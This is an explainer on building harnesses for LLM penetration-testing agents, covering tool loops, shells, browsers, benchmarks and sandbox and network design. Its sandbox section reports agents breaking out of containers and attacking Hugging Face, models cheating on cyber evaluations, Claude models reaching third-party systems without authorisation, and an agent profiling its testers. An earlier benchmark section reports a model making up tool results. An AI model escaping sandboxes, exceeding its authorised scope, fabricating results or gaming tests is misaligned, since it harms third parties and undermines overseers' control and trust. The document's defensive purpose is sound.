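# Components of an LLM Agent Harness for Security Tasks

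## What an agent harness is and what a penetration test demands of it

An agent harness is the software around a large language model that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Security researchers build harnesses so that models can carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a computer system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does.

A bare model cannot do this work because it only produces text. It reads a passage and continues it one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in during one call, and it keeps nothing from the call afterward. If asked which services a server runs, a bare model can write a suitable scanning command, but it cannot run the command.

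A person could copy the command into a terminal, paste the output back and ask what to do next. A harness automates these steps. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) identifies two additions as the minimum: memory, to carry information from one call to the next, and tools, to act on the environment. With these, a program can run a loop. It sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, carries out the action specified in the reply, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. In the best-known version, the ReAct loop, the model also writes some reasoning before it acts.

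The request inside the reply is a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its arguments. The harness carries out the call and returns the result. Because the message is structured, the harness can check it before running anything. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists typical checks: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the action needs a person's approval, and whether the file path is inside the permitted folder. An agent is the model and its harness working together toward a goal over many steps.

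### Harness, scaffold and parts

Researchers use "harness", "scaffold" and "agent" inconsistently. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms and reserves "agent" for the model and its prompting, excluding the harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent. Raschka defines a harness as a "software scaffold around an agent" but uses "coding agent" and "coding harness" more or less interchangeably. Other writers use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run, such as the standing instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the program that executes the run. Gertler and colleagues drop that distinction because a running harness keeps rebuilding and extending the same material. For security work, the practical choice is to use both words for everything around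 the model.

The distinction between model and harness matters when a run fails. Wang and colleagues scanned a public collection of failed runs, including 58 by Magentic-One, a team of agents that answers research questions. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter rejected a request, which stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the human annotators who labelled the collection blamed a different agent, mostly the one browsing the web.

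Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight parts. They include a part only if it recurs across systems, has its own mechanism or way of failing, and could plausibly change capability, safety, cost or how easily people can audit the agent. Their example is a research agent that browses the web, but each part has a counterpart in a penetration test.

| Part | What it controls | Example from a penetration test |
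|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent splits up a task, orders its actions and stops | Choosing which service to examine next |
| Context and memory | What the model sees at each call and what lasts between calls | A list of the hosts and passwords found so far |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions are on offer and how text becomes action | A command line, a browser, a port scanner |
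| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | Notes on how to read a scanner's output |
| Sandboxing | Technical limits on files, network and processes | A network rule that blocks every address outside the agreed range |
| Permission model | What the agent may do freely, with approval, or never | A person's approval before any action that could take a service down |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on outputs, and records of the run | Confirming that a password works before reporting it |
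| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries and time limits | Resuming after a lost connection |

Sandboxing and permissions can fail independently, although they look similar. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete something it had no authority to delete, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

Other breakdowns divide the same software differently. Raschka lists six parts, including reusing unchanged prompt text between calls and delegating work to subagents, and he puts permissions under tools. The eight-part scheme is also based on evidence from coding agents. Gertler and colleagues call its fit to other kinds of work a hypothesis, and it could need changes for penetration testing.

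### The phases of a penetration test

What separates a penetration test from a crime is permission. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* puts authorisation and scope at the very start, before any scanning, in line with the US government's technical guide to security testing, NIST SP 800-115. The attack itself then has four phases in the account of Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*:

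- Reconnaissance: the testers gather information about the target.
- Enumeration: they identify the services it runs and the possible ways in.
- Exploitation: they use a weakness to gain access.
- Post-exploitation: they find out how far that access reaches, by gaining higher privileges on the same machine or by moving to other machines, which testers call lateral movement.

A written report closes the job, with the findings, the evidence and advice on repairs.

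The work is less orderly than the phases make it sound. Deng and colleagues describe a search that starts broad, across everything the target exposes, and then goes deep along whichever path looks promising. Testers must repeatedly decide whether to put more effort into a path or abandon it, and a password found on the fourth machine can make a path they abandoned on the first worth trying again.

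### What makes the work hard for an agent

A penetration-testing agent mostly cannot read the program it is testing, whereas a coding agent can usually read the program it is changing. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) surveys systems for "black-box" testing, where the tester starts with no knowledge of the target's code or layout and learns only from how its exposed parts respond. If a port doesn't respond, the service may be down or a firewall may be dropping the traffic. As Deng and colleagues note, a real system may also have no exploitable weakness, so twenty failed attempts in a row could mean that the agent is working badly or that the target has no weakness to exploit.

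Actions also change the target. A wrong password guess can lock an account, and a crashed service stays down until somebody restarts it. Retrying can also be unsafe. Wang and colleagues point out that an action may have succeeded even if no reply arrives, because the reply can get lost. They cite UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark in which naive retries after a lost acknowledgment duplicated the action's effect in 53% of trials.

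Tool use is another source of failure. Deng and colleagues took 200 records of failed attempts by five penetration-testing systems, and two researchers sorted them by cause. Missing tools and wrong command syntax accounted for 26% of the failures, and misread output and gaps in knowledge for another 16%. Wang and colleagues report an experiment with deliberately broken tools in which agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. A scanner that times out and lists no open ports produces a plausible wrong value of this kind.

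In a further 18% of the failures, the agent lost information it had found earlier. Typically, it found a password during reconnaissance, but the password was no longer in its working history by the time exploitation began. Deng and colleagues' agent, PentestGPT v2, made a median of 87 model calls per target on single machines and 234 on a small company network, so a finding from call 10 may matter at call 60 or call 200.

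A larger context window helps with this but does not solve it. Chen and colleagues distinguish three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether a system keeps information over time. A harness that keeps good notes can get a model with a small context window through a long task, but even a model with a huge window starts each new session with no memory of earlier ones unless something outside the model keeps a record.

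### The arithmetic of long runs

If a run needs all N of its steps to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the run succeeds with probability pᴺ. A 100-step run succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 0.6% of the time if each is 95% reliable.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for run length. With per-step reliability p, an agent can complete a run of about ln(s) / ln(p) steps with probability s. For an even chance of success, that gives about 14 steps at 95% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible run ten times as long.

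Retries can improve the chance of finishing with even less effort. In the same 95% case, if the harness notices each failure and retries once with an independent 95% chance of success, a step fails only if both attempts fail, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of completing 100 steps is then 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or 78%.

That result depends heavily on the second attempt being independent of the first, which it often isn't. If the agent lacks the right tool or has a wrong belief about the target, the retry fails for the same reason. If half of all failures have a lasting cause of this kind, each step succeeds 97.4% of the time even with the retry, and the chance of completing every step drops from 78% to 7%.

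Some models also make more errors when their history already contains errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being free of mistakes after 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history held, the worse the models did at turn 100. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reason before answering, which most current agents use.

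Evidence from working agents points the same way but is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues cite figures from SWE-agent, an early coding harness, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks make both the first failure and the next more likely, so some of that gap probably reflects task difficulty rather than the effect of the first failure.

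Dependence between errors can also push the odds of an error-free run above pᴺ. If errors cluster in a few runs, more of the other runs finish without any. Chen and colleagues call independent errors a useful null model, not a law, and see outcomes splitting into fine and disastrous. Their main example is Vending-Bench, in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to the context window filling up.

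Wang and colleagues offer a toy model that fits this better. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. The parameters are illustrative. Errors enter at the same rate in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from noticing and repairing mistakes, and a harness can help with that considerably without any change to the LLM.

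### The test beds

Commercial penetration tests produce confidential reports about private systems, so researchers measure agents on practice targets instead. These evaluations leave out much of the job. The targets have no employees who could be tricked into revealing a password over the phone and no fragile client systems to protect, and the usual scores count flags found or machines taken over but ignore the report.

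The XBOW challenges are the smallest in scale. XBOW, a company that develops AI for penetration testing, released 104 of them in 2024. According to *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024), the company hired outside penetration-testing firms to design the challenges and gave them a list of vulnerability classes to cover. Each challenge is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task that runs as an isolated web application, and the agent solves it by finding a hidden string called the flag. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) used 30 of the challenges and gave its agents only the web address to start from.

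Deng and colleagues say the typical solution takes one to three steps. The challenges are a good test of whether an agent can recognise and use a particular weakness, but they reveal little about its ability to plan because each has a single service with no network behind it. The agent can also assume that a solution exists. Waisman could vouch that the challenges were new to every model when they came out, but they have now been public for two years. They contain a canary string, which marks them for exclusion from training data, but this works only if developers respect it.

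In the PentestGPT benchmark, an agent must carry out a complete attack on a single machine, starting from outside with no access and ending with root (full administrative control). The benchmark has 13 machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub, two libraries of practice targets, and splits the attack on each machine into 9 to 22 subtasks. Because each target is separate, the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent can move through a network.

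Its machines are also retired ones with published walkthroughs, so a model may have already seen the solutions. There is evidence of this problem in an earlier study, described by Peng and colleagues, that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an old set of CTF tasks. In 38.4% of runs, the model made up tool results instead of waiting for real ones, and the made-up output sometimes contained the correct flag.

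Game of Active Directory (GOAD) adds a network of machines. Active Directory is the Microsoft system many companies use to manage accounts and permissions, and a domain is a group of accounts and computers administered together. OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory* lists GOAD as a practice lab of five virtual machines in three domains. A successful attack usually chains five to ten steps across several machines, using passwords found on one to get into the next. If each call were 99% reliable, pᴺ would give a run of 234 calls about a 10% chance of being error-free, yet PentestGPT v2 took over four of the five machines in all three trials. Its calls may have been extremely reliable, but more likely many of its mistakes did not stop the attack. Deng and colleagues consider GOAD the closest of the current benchmarks to a real company network, though it has no social engineering or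 time pressure. It is also so vulnerable by design that OWASP warns against connecting it to the internet without isolation.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks for practising or measuring attack and defence. The Incalmo paper describes a system for multi-stage attacks and ten environments of 25 to 50 machines each, modelled on public accounts of real breaches and on earlier academic work. The agent's goal is to steal particular data or reach a particular machine. It has to remember which machines it controls and which passwords it holds, and use each foothold to reach the next. Peng and colleagues caution against generalising from ranges to large company networks, which are more complex and change during a test.

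## Shells and browsers: how the agent acts and observes

A penetration-testing agent acts on its target mostly through a command shell, a text interface for running programs. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a 630-line Python harness that acts only by running commands on a Linux machine inside the target network. With either Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3 Flash, the harness took over all three domains of the GOAD practice network in three of five runs.

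### The path of one command

Before the harness can run a command, such as a scan for machines on a network with a particular port open, it has to parse the command from the model's reply. *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, comes with a simple agent that writes the command after a fixed label and ends it with a marker. Most newer harnesses use structured tool calls instead.

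The harness then sends the command to the execution host, the machine that runs the agent's commands. Cochise does this over SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote machine, and keeps its own code and logs on a separate computer. The shell on the execution host starts the scanner, and the harness waits.

A harness needs to limit how long it waits for a command, because some commands take hours or never finish. In one Cybench run, the agent tried to scan 65,536 addresses, and the command timed out after 120 seconds. The agent's notes on that step record only the timeout, not which addresses had already been scanned. A longer limit would have let the scan get further, but it would also let a frozen program hold up the run for longer.

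When the program ends, the harness collects its standard output, which carries results, and its standard error, which carries warnings and error messages. The program also returns an exit code, which is zero by convention if it succeeded. Cochise logs both streams along with the exact command. A harness that drops standard error hides some failures, because a scanner that crashed at the start and one that found nothing could both return blank text. Finally, the harness adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

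### Fresh shells and persistent sessions

A harness can start a new shell for every command or keep one open for the whole run. If it starts a new shell each time, every command begins in the default folder with the default settings, and any folder change, variable or login to another machine from an earlier call is lost. An agent that changes folder in one call and runs a script in the next will get a "file not found" error, and may wrongly conclude that the script doesn't exist. It can avoid this by putting both steps into one command.

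Files remain available between steps because they are on disk. MAPTA, the system presented in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025), uses this to keep login cookies, word lists and compiled helper programs for later steps. All the agents on a job share one container, an isolated Linux environment, but each has its own prompt and history.

A persistent session keeps the current folder, variables and logins between commands, but it also keeps problems. One frozen program can block every command after it, and a setting changed at step 10 can break something at step 50. Because the shell doesn't exit after each command, the harness also has no clear signal that a command has finished. It has to wait for the shell's prompt to reappear or guess from a period without output. AutoPentest, one of the systems that Peng and colleagues survey, offers a temporary shell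 for one-off commands and a persistent one for work that builds on earlier steps.

Cochise creates a new executor, the component that issues commands, for each task and discards it afterward. Happe and Cito point out that replacing the executor neither resets the execution host nor undoes side effects in the target. The next executor may therefore encounter leftover files or locked accounts with no record of what caused them, unless the planner passes that information on.

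### Programs that wait for an answer

A simple run-and-return shell gives the agent a program's output only after the program exits. Some programs keep running until the user quits, such as a debugger (which pauses another program so the user can inspect its memory), a login session on a remote server, or a network service that shows a menu and waits for a choice. If the agent starts one of these, the harness waits until the time limit expires, and the session is lost along with whatever the agent had set up in it.

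An agent can sometimes get around this by supplying all the input in advance, but only if it knows what to send before it sees any output. If a server sends a new random number on each connection and expects a reply computed from it, the agent has to read the number and answer over the same connection.

Ordinary commands can also become interactive unexpectedly. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the multi-agent system VulnBot tried to use a tool it had failed to install. The operating system displayed a prompt offering to install it, nothing in the harness could respond, and the run froze. CyberStrike, another system, froze in similar ways. Peng and colleagues attribute these freezes to a design common to most current systems, in which the harness reads a program's output but cannot detect when the program is waiting for input.

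EnIGMA (2024), an agent for capture-the-flag tasks, introduced special commands that hold a session open between calls. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reused the interface. One group of commands controls a debugger and can set breakpoints, the places where the program should pause. Another connects to a server and sends it one line at a time, so the model can read the server's reply before it writes the next line. EnIGMA also had tools for disassembly and decompilation, which turn a compiled program into a more readable form.

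CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero (2025) both gave models this interface when generating training data. Both warn that models may not use the special tools regularly, and an interactive tool can help only if the model chooses it over the plain shell.

Cybench tested a more general solution, a pseudoterminal, which stays open and accepts keystrokes, including Ctrl+C to interrupt a program. It compared this with its standard run-and-return agent, counting the best of three attempts on each task. An unguided agent had 15 steps per attempt. A guided agent was led through the task as a series of smaller questions, or subtasks, with 5 steps for each.

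| Model and condition | Run-and-return shell | Pseudoterminal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no guidance | 7 of 40 tasks | 8 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided by subtasks | 7 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| GPT-4o, no guidance | 7 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-4o, guided by subtasks | 9 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

A difference of one task could easily be chance, but the transcripts show a reason for the two models to diverge. The pseudoterminal's extra control helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hindered GPT-4o, which often failed to operate the terminal correctly. The pseudoterminal runs a command only after it receives a newline, the equivalent of pressing Enter. GPT-4o often left the newline out, so its commands didn't run. In one attempt it took eight more turns to add one, then went back to leaving it out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the newline reliably. On the task with the 65,536-address scan, the model saw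 that the scan was making little progress, interrupted it, scanned ten addresses instead and connected to the service it was looking for.

Later systems have mostly gone back to simple shells. *D-CIPHER* (2025) deliberately leaves out interactive tools like EnIGMA's. Its agents run shell commands and create files, with dedicated tools only for the reverse-engineering program Ghidra, which has no direct command-line interface. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) evaluates models on Cybench with a shell, Python and a tool for submitting the flag. Bouchari and colleagues gave their own web-testing agents a command tool and a Python tool. Claude Code, the general coding agent they used as a baseline, had more tools but relied almost entirely on reading files and running shell commands.

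Scripts now do much of the work that interactive tools were meant for. The model writes a short program that opens a connection, reads the server's message, computes a reply and sends it. The harness runs the program as an ordinary command that starts and finishes. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) argues that many steps in web testing are programming tasks of this type, with the script's variables keeping track of what has happened so far.

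A script is less convenient when the agent doesn't know what the other program will prompt for. For each guess, the agent has to edit the script and rerun it from the start, which is slow if the interesting behaviour appears only after several exchanges. None of these later studies compares interactive tools with scripts on a current model, so the move to simple shells is weak evidence that interactive tools have stopped being useful. It does suggest that agents can do a lot without them.

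### Output that is too long

A single command can return more text than fits in the model's context window. In one of Peng and colleagues' runs, a system called CTFSOLVER tried every possible user number on a web application's admin page. The combined result exceeded the window, and the session crashed. Shortening the earlier history would not have helped, because this result was too big by itself.

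The simplest protection is to cut the text short. HackSynth, another system in the survey, keeps only the beginning of each output, up to a set number of characters. This loses the end, where many tools print their totals and Python prints the error that crashed a program.

If a shell command returns more than 30,000 characters, AutoPentest keeps only the first 3,000 and the last 3,000. That discards 80% of an output just over the threshold and 98% of one with 300,000 characters. If a scanner lists machines in order of address, those in the middle of the list are lost, yet the remaining text still has a normal opening and closing summary. A harness should therefore mark the cut and state how much is missing. Otherwise, the agent may conclude that a machine doesn't exist when the harness has removed its entry.

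When an output exceeds a set number of lines, EnIGMA saves it to a file instead and shows the model a warning with a command for opening the file. This preserves the full output, but the agent has to decide to open the file, and searching it takes further calls. If the agent searches for "password" but the file labels the password "pwd", the search will miss it.

Some harnesses ask a language model to pick out the important parts of long results. xOffense does this for results above 8,000 characters and discards the rest of the text. This may remove details that matter later. For example, a software version number can seem unimportant until the agent learns that this version has a known weakness. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison from EnIGMA in which an overly simple summariser lowered the success rate by 2.6%. Summaries of a whole run carry a similar risk on a larger scale.

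Peng and colleagues recommend limiting a command's output before running it, rather than repairing the output afterward. For example, an agent can set a scanner to list only open ports, or count matching lines before reading them. A filter can also hide information, but the agent has a record of what it requested.

### What a browser adds to plain web requests

An agent can test a website from the shell with curl, a program that sends a web request and prints the server's reply. For an older or simpler site, the reply contains almost everything on the page. Many modern sites send a nearly empty page with scripts that build the rest in the browser. If a script creates the login form, curl's output contains the script but no form.

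*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) lists other things that a plain-text copy of a page misses. Styling can hide an element or place another on top of it. Some content arrives only after the page has loaded. Pages can also keep data in the browser's storage and read it later.

The browser has a less clear advantage in handling login sessions. After a successful login, a server typically sends a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with every later request. Curl can also store and return cookies if the agent tells it to. The browser saves more work when a page's scripts compute a security token for each request, because an agent using curl would have to find that logic in the code and reproduce it.

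Plain requests give a tester more control than a browser does. For instance, a form may refuse a negative price, but that check often runs only in the browser. By sending the request directly, a tester can find out whether the server also rejects a negative price. A harness with a browser therefore still needs a way to send requests directly.

An agent most clearly needs a browser when it tests for cross-site scripting (XSS), a weakness that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. Loading the page in a real browser shows whether the script runs. Finding the script's text in the server's reply doesn't prove that the attack works, because the browser may display the text instead of running it.

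### Page source, accessibility tree or screenshot

A browser agent observes the page, acts, and observes again. A model cannot take in a web page the way a person does, so the harness has to convert the page into a form the model can process. Three forms are common, and harnesses often combine them.

| Form | What the model receives | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page source | The page's HTML code, either as the server sent it or after scripts have changed it | Grows with the page; much of the text may be layout code | How the page looks, and what covers what; the version from the server also lacks anything scripts add |
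| Accessibility tree | A structured text outline of buttons, fields and headings, of the kind screen readers use | Usually less than the source, but still grows with the page | Developers' comments, hidden form fields, script code, images without a description |
| Screenshot | A picture of the visible screen | Depends on image size, not on the length of the page; needs a model that can read images | Anything off screen or invisible; sometimes the exact characters in a long string |

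Page source is more valuable in security work than in general web browsing, despite its length. A penetration tester often finds the first clue in hidden fields and developers' comments, which a shopping assistant can ignore.

Screenshots are especially unreliable for reading exact text. *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a whole desktop by mouse and keyboard, and accepted flags with up to five wrong characters to allow for misreadings. A real server would reject a password or session token with even one wrong character, so an agent that works from screenshots needs some way to copy such strings as text.

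The form of observation also limits how the agent can act. An agent working from a screenshot typically clicks at a position on the screen, while one working from the page source or accessibility tree can name the button to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines the gap between looking and acting, during which the page may change. If a banner appears while the model is writing its reply, a click at a fixed position can land on something else. Naming the button avoids this error, though the button's function may also have changed.

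Ren and colleagues compared three conditions on 36 web-based capture-the-flag tasks: a screenshot alone, a screenshot with the accessibility tree, and a screenshot divided into marked regions. Six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, had up to 30 steps per task. The average success rates were 3.24%, 3.24% and 2.78%, with no statistically significant difference. They conclude that the main obstacles are reasoning, planning and tool use, not perception.

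That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence. Each condition had 216 combinations of model and task (six models, 36 tasks), so the averages correspond to only seven, seven and six solved tasks. Three of the six models solved nothing in any condition. When agents fail almost every task, even a large difference between forms of observation might not show up in the score. The study also used models far less capable than current ones, and it didn't test page source alone or the accessibility tree alone.

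### Evidence from web-testing agents

David and Gervais ran MAPTA with GPT-5 on all 104 XBOW challenges. For these tests the agent acted through shell commands and Python, without a browser tool, and curl was by far its most common command. It solved 80 challenges, or 76.9%. The results varied a great deal by type of weakness:

- Broken authorisation, where a user can reach data or functions that should be off limits: 24 of 29.
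- Cross-site scripting: 13 of 23.
- Blind SQL injection, where the tester must infer a database's answers from delays or small changes in the page: none of 3.

The missing browser may not fully explain MAPTA's weak result on cross-site scripting, because MAPTA also failed every blind SQL injection challenge, and those don't need a browser. Cross-site scripting does happen in the browser, while broken authorisation usually shows up in the server's replies, which curl can read. David and Gervais suggest better construction of test inputs for both cross-site scripting and blind SQL injection, and better handling of the page's structure for cross-site scripting.

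Dhakal and colleagues' results suggest that the missing browser was even less decisive. They ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, on the same benchmark without adding any browser-based checking. With GPT-5, the model MAPTA used, Codex solved 71.7% of the cross-site scripting challenges over two passes, compared with MAPTA's 57%. With no change to the harness's tools, newer models raised Codex's score to 93.5% (GPT-5.2) and 95.7% (GPT-5.5).

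A browser may still be necessary for finding cross-site scripting on a client's site. In XBOW challenges, the agent knows its attack worked when it gets the flag. A real website gives no such confirmation, so the tester has to see the script run. An agent with a shell but no browser tool might also still start a browser from its own script.

Results from a system with a browser are hard to compare with these. *AWE* (2026) presents a web-testing agent that, according to Dhakal and colleagues, uses a browser to verify its findings. It solved 54 of the 104 challenges, well below MAPTA's 80, but it used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of GPT-5 and had a different design throughout. Dhakal and colleagues note that it did better than MAPTA on some types of injection attack. This is consistent with browser checks helping there, but AWE also had specialised procedures for those types.

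A more controlled result comes from *SpiderSapien* (2026), a web crawler and security scanner that uses a language model to fill in forms. The study removed one component at a time and measured how much of each application's server code the scanner ran. Adding the language model increased this coverage by 42% on average, and a better method of finding clickable and fillable elements increased it by 32%. The scanner evidently has to find a page's controls and enter values that the application will accept before it can reach the code behind them.

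Despite its greater coverage, the full system found only 13 of the 28 cross-site scripting flaws that the version without the language model found. Different paths through an application seem to expose different weaknesses, so a second run with another crawling method may be worthwhile.

None of these studies measures the browser's contribution by running the same model and harness with and without one. The XBOW challenges would be a poor test, because David and Gervais describe them as relatively simple applications without the extensive JavaScript they would expect in larger ones. A browser would be more likely to matter on sites that use scripts to build pages and manage logins.

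## Sandboxes, network access and limits of scope

An agent's shell and browser run on an execution host. The developer sets up this machine to give the agent the tools and permissions it needs, and to protect everyone else from the agent's commands. A sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what those commands can reach, often serves both aims because it starts each run in the same clean state and the developer can delete it afterward.

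The two aims conflict in practice. Some port scans need administrator rights, and an agent that can't install a missing tool may get stuck, but every extra right increases the damage a bad command can do. A tester's own laptop would be convenient for the agent because it already has many tools, but it would be a poor sandbox because it also holds saved client passwords.

### Containers and virtual machines

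Developers usually build a sandbox from a container or a virtual machine. The main difference between them is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware for every other program. Containers use the host's kernel, which gives each container its own view of files, processes and network, so the programs inside appear to have a computer to themselves. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, and a program called a hypervisor divides the host's real hardware among the virtual machines.

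An agent that exploits a kernel flaw from inside a container may gain control of the host and every other container on it. Inside a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the agent control of that machine only. It would need another flaw, usually in the hypervisor, to get further. But a virtual machine has to start a whole operating system and usually takes more memory, which matters to a researcher who wants hundreds of runs in parallel. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (2026) calls ordinary containers insufficient for highly untrusted code written by agents. It recommends microVMs, which are pared-down virtual machines that keep their own kernel.

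Configuration matters as much as the type of sandbox. To make a tool work, developers sometimes share the host's folders with a container or give it extra rights over the host, which can let an agent escape without exploiting a kernel flaw. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a benchmark of container breakouts called SandboxEscapeBench. AISI found that advanced models could reliably escape containers with common misconfigurations when prompted to. A carelessly configured container is therefore a poor barrier against a capable agent, though the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would try to escape without a prompt. The Defense One article *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* describes how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their containers and attacked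 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Neither type of sandbox restricts the network by itself. An agent inside an intact virtual machine can attack any server the machine can reach.

### Harness, execution host and target on separate machines

Cochise, the small Python harness from the previous section, spreads the work over three locations. Its tests start as if an attacker had already taken over one computer inside a company, so the execution host sits inside the target network.

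| Location | What it holds | What it needs to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Harness host | Cochise's code, settings and logs | The model provider, over the internet; the execution host, over SSH |
| Execution host | Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with penetration-testing tools | The target network |
| Target network | The five Windows machines of the GOAD practice lab | Nothing outside the lab |

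The boundary between the harness host and the execution host protects the experiment from the agent. The agent can run any command on the execution host, even a destructive one, but it cannot change Cochise's code, settings or logs. Happe and Cito also want to prevent an attack from spreading from a compromised target back to the harness host. The credentials for calling the model are stored on the harness host, so an attacker who took over the execution host would not find them there. These protections depend on SSH logins working only from the harness host to the execution host. If a developer leaves a password for the harness host on the execution host, the agent or an attacker could use it to log in to the harness host.

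Logs on a separate machine are better evidence after something goes wrong, because the agent could not edit them. They can still be incomplete, because a script can open connections that appear in neither the command that ran it nor its output. A record of network traffic, kept outside the execution host, would include those connections.

The other boundary surrounds the target network and protects systems outside it. The harness host needs internet access only if the model runs in the cloud, and the execution host and the targets can stay offline in either case. Happe and Cito say this isolation limits the damage a rogue agent can do.

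Cochise has no boundary protecting the execution host from the targets. Its design treats the host as trusted and the lab as the only thing under attack. That is reasonable for GOAD, whose machines don't attack the host. In a network with active defenders, or one that a real intruder had already entered, a target could attack the execution host, and the developer should assume that any password stored there might leak.

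### How much of the internet to allow

A sandbox and a network rule limit different things, so a developer has to decide on network access separately. The developer has roughly three options, and each reduces realism or safety to some degree.

| Policy | Cost to realism | Cost to safety |
|---|---|---|
| No internet | The agent can't download tools or look up documentation, and parts of a target that depend on outside services may not work | Lowest, provided the connection is really off |
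| Approved list of destinations | A missing entry can stop a legitimate approach, and somebody has to maintain the list | An approved service may itself offer a route further out |
| Open internet | Lowest, since a human attacker would have the same access | Every system and person online is within reach |

Evaluators want to know what a model could do for a real attacker, who can search the web and download software, so an offline test may underestimate the model's capability. But open access can make a score too high, because an agent may find a published walkthrough of the practice machine during the test. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating takes many forms, and an internet connection makes it easy to look up the answer.

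Developers can recover some of the lost realism without opening the connection. They can install a wide range of tools in advance, or keep a local copy of a software library that the agent can download from but not upload to. This works less well for hard tasks because the developer may not know which tools the agent will need.

A test for a client leaves less choice about network access. If the client's website is on the internet, the agent has to reach it there, and the approved list should match the scope in the contract. That scope can be difficult to write down because a website may use one company for logins and another for payments, and the client usually can't authorise an attack on either.

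A developer who chooses "no internet" also has to check that the connection is off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to real companies or other third parties. The same outside partner had built all four. Each time, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

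Finding these cases took far more work than preventing them would have. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and one of those contained the fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. One safeguard is to try to reach an outside address from the execution host before each evaluation and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

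An approved list should block everything by default and allow only the destinations that the task requires. Daily AI in Testing Briefing warns against treating such a list as an absolute boundary, citing an incident, analysed by GitLab, in which a model escaped its sandbox through a weakness in an approved software package service. It recommends that each approved service require its own narrow credentials, so that a request is not trusted merely because it comes from the sandbox.

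Lists of destinations are also coarse. A rule that allows all traffic to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lets an agent download tools, but it also lets the agent open an account, publish code and write to strangers. The developer needs a finer rule, such as one that permits only downloads from named projects.

Even with limited access, an agent can learn about the people testing it. In April 2026 AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. OpenClaw identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but says the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. Besides the privacy problem, this could spoil an evaluation, because an agent that knows who is testing it may behave differently.

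### Limits in the harness and limits in the prompt

The scope of a penetration test covers actions as well as addresses. A client may allow testers to find a weak password but not to change it. A network rule usually can't enforce that distinction, but the harness often can. Happe and Cito call the harness the natural place for safety limits, because every action the agent requests has to pass through it.

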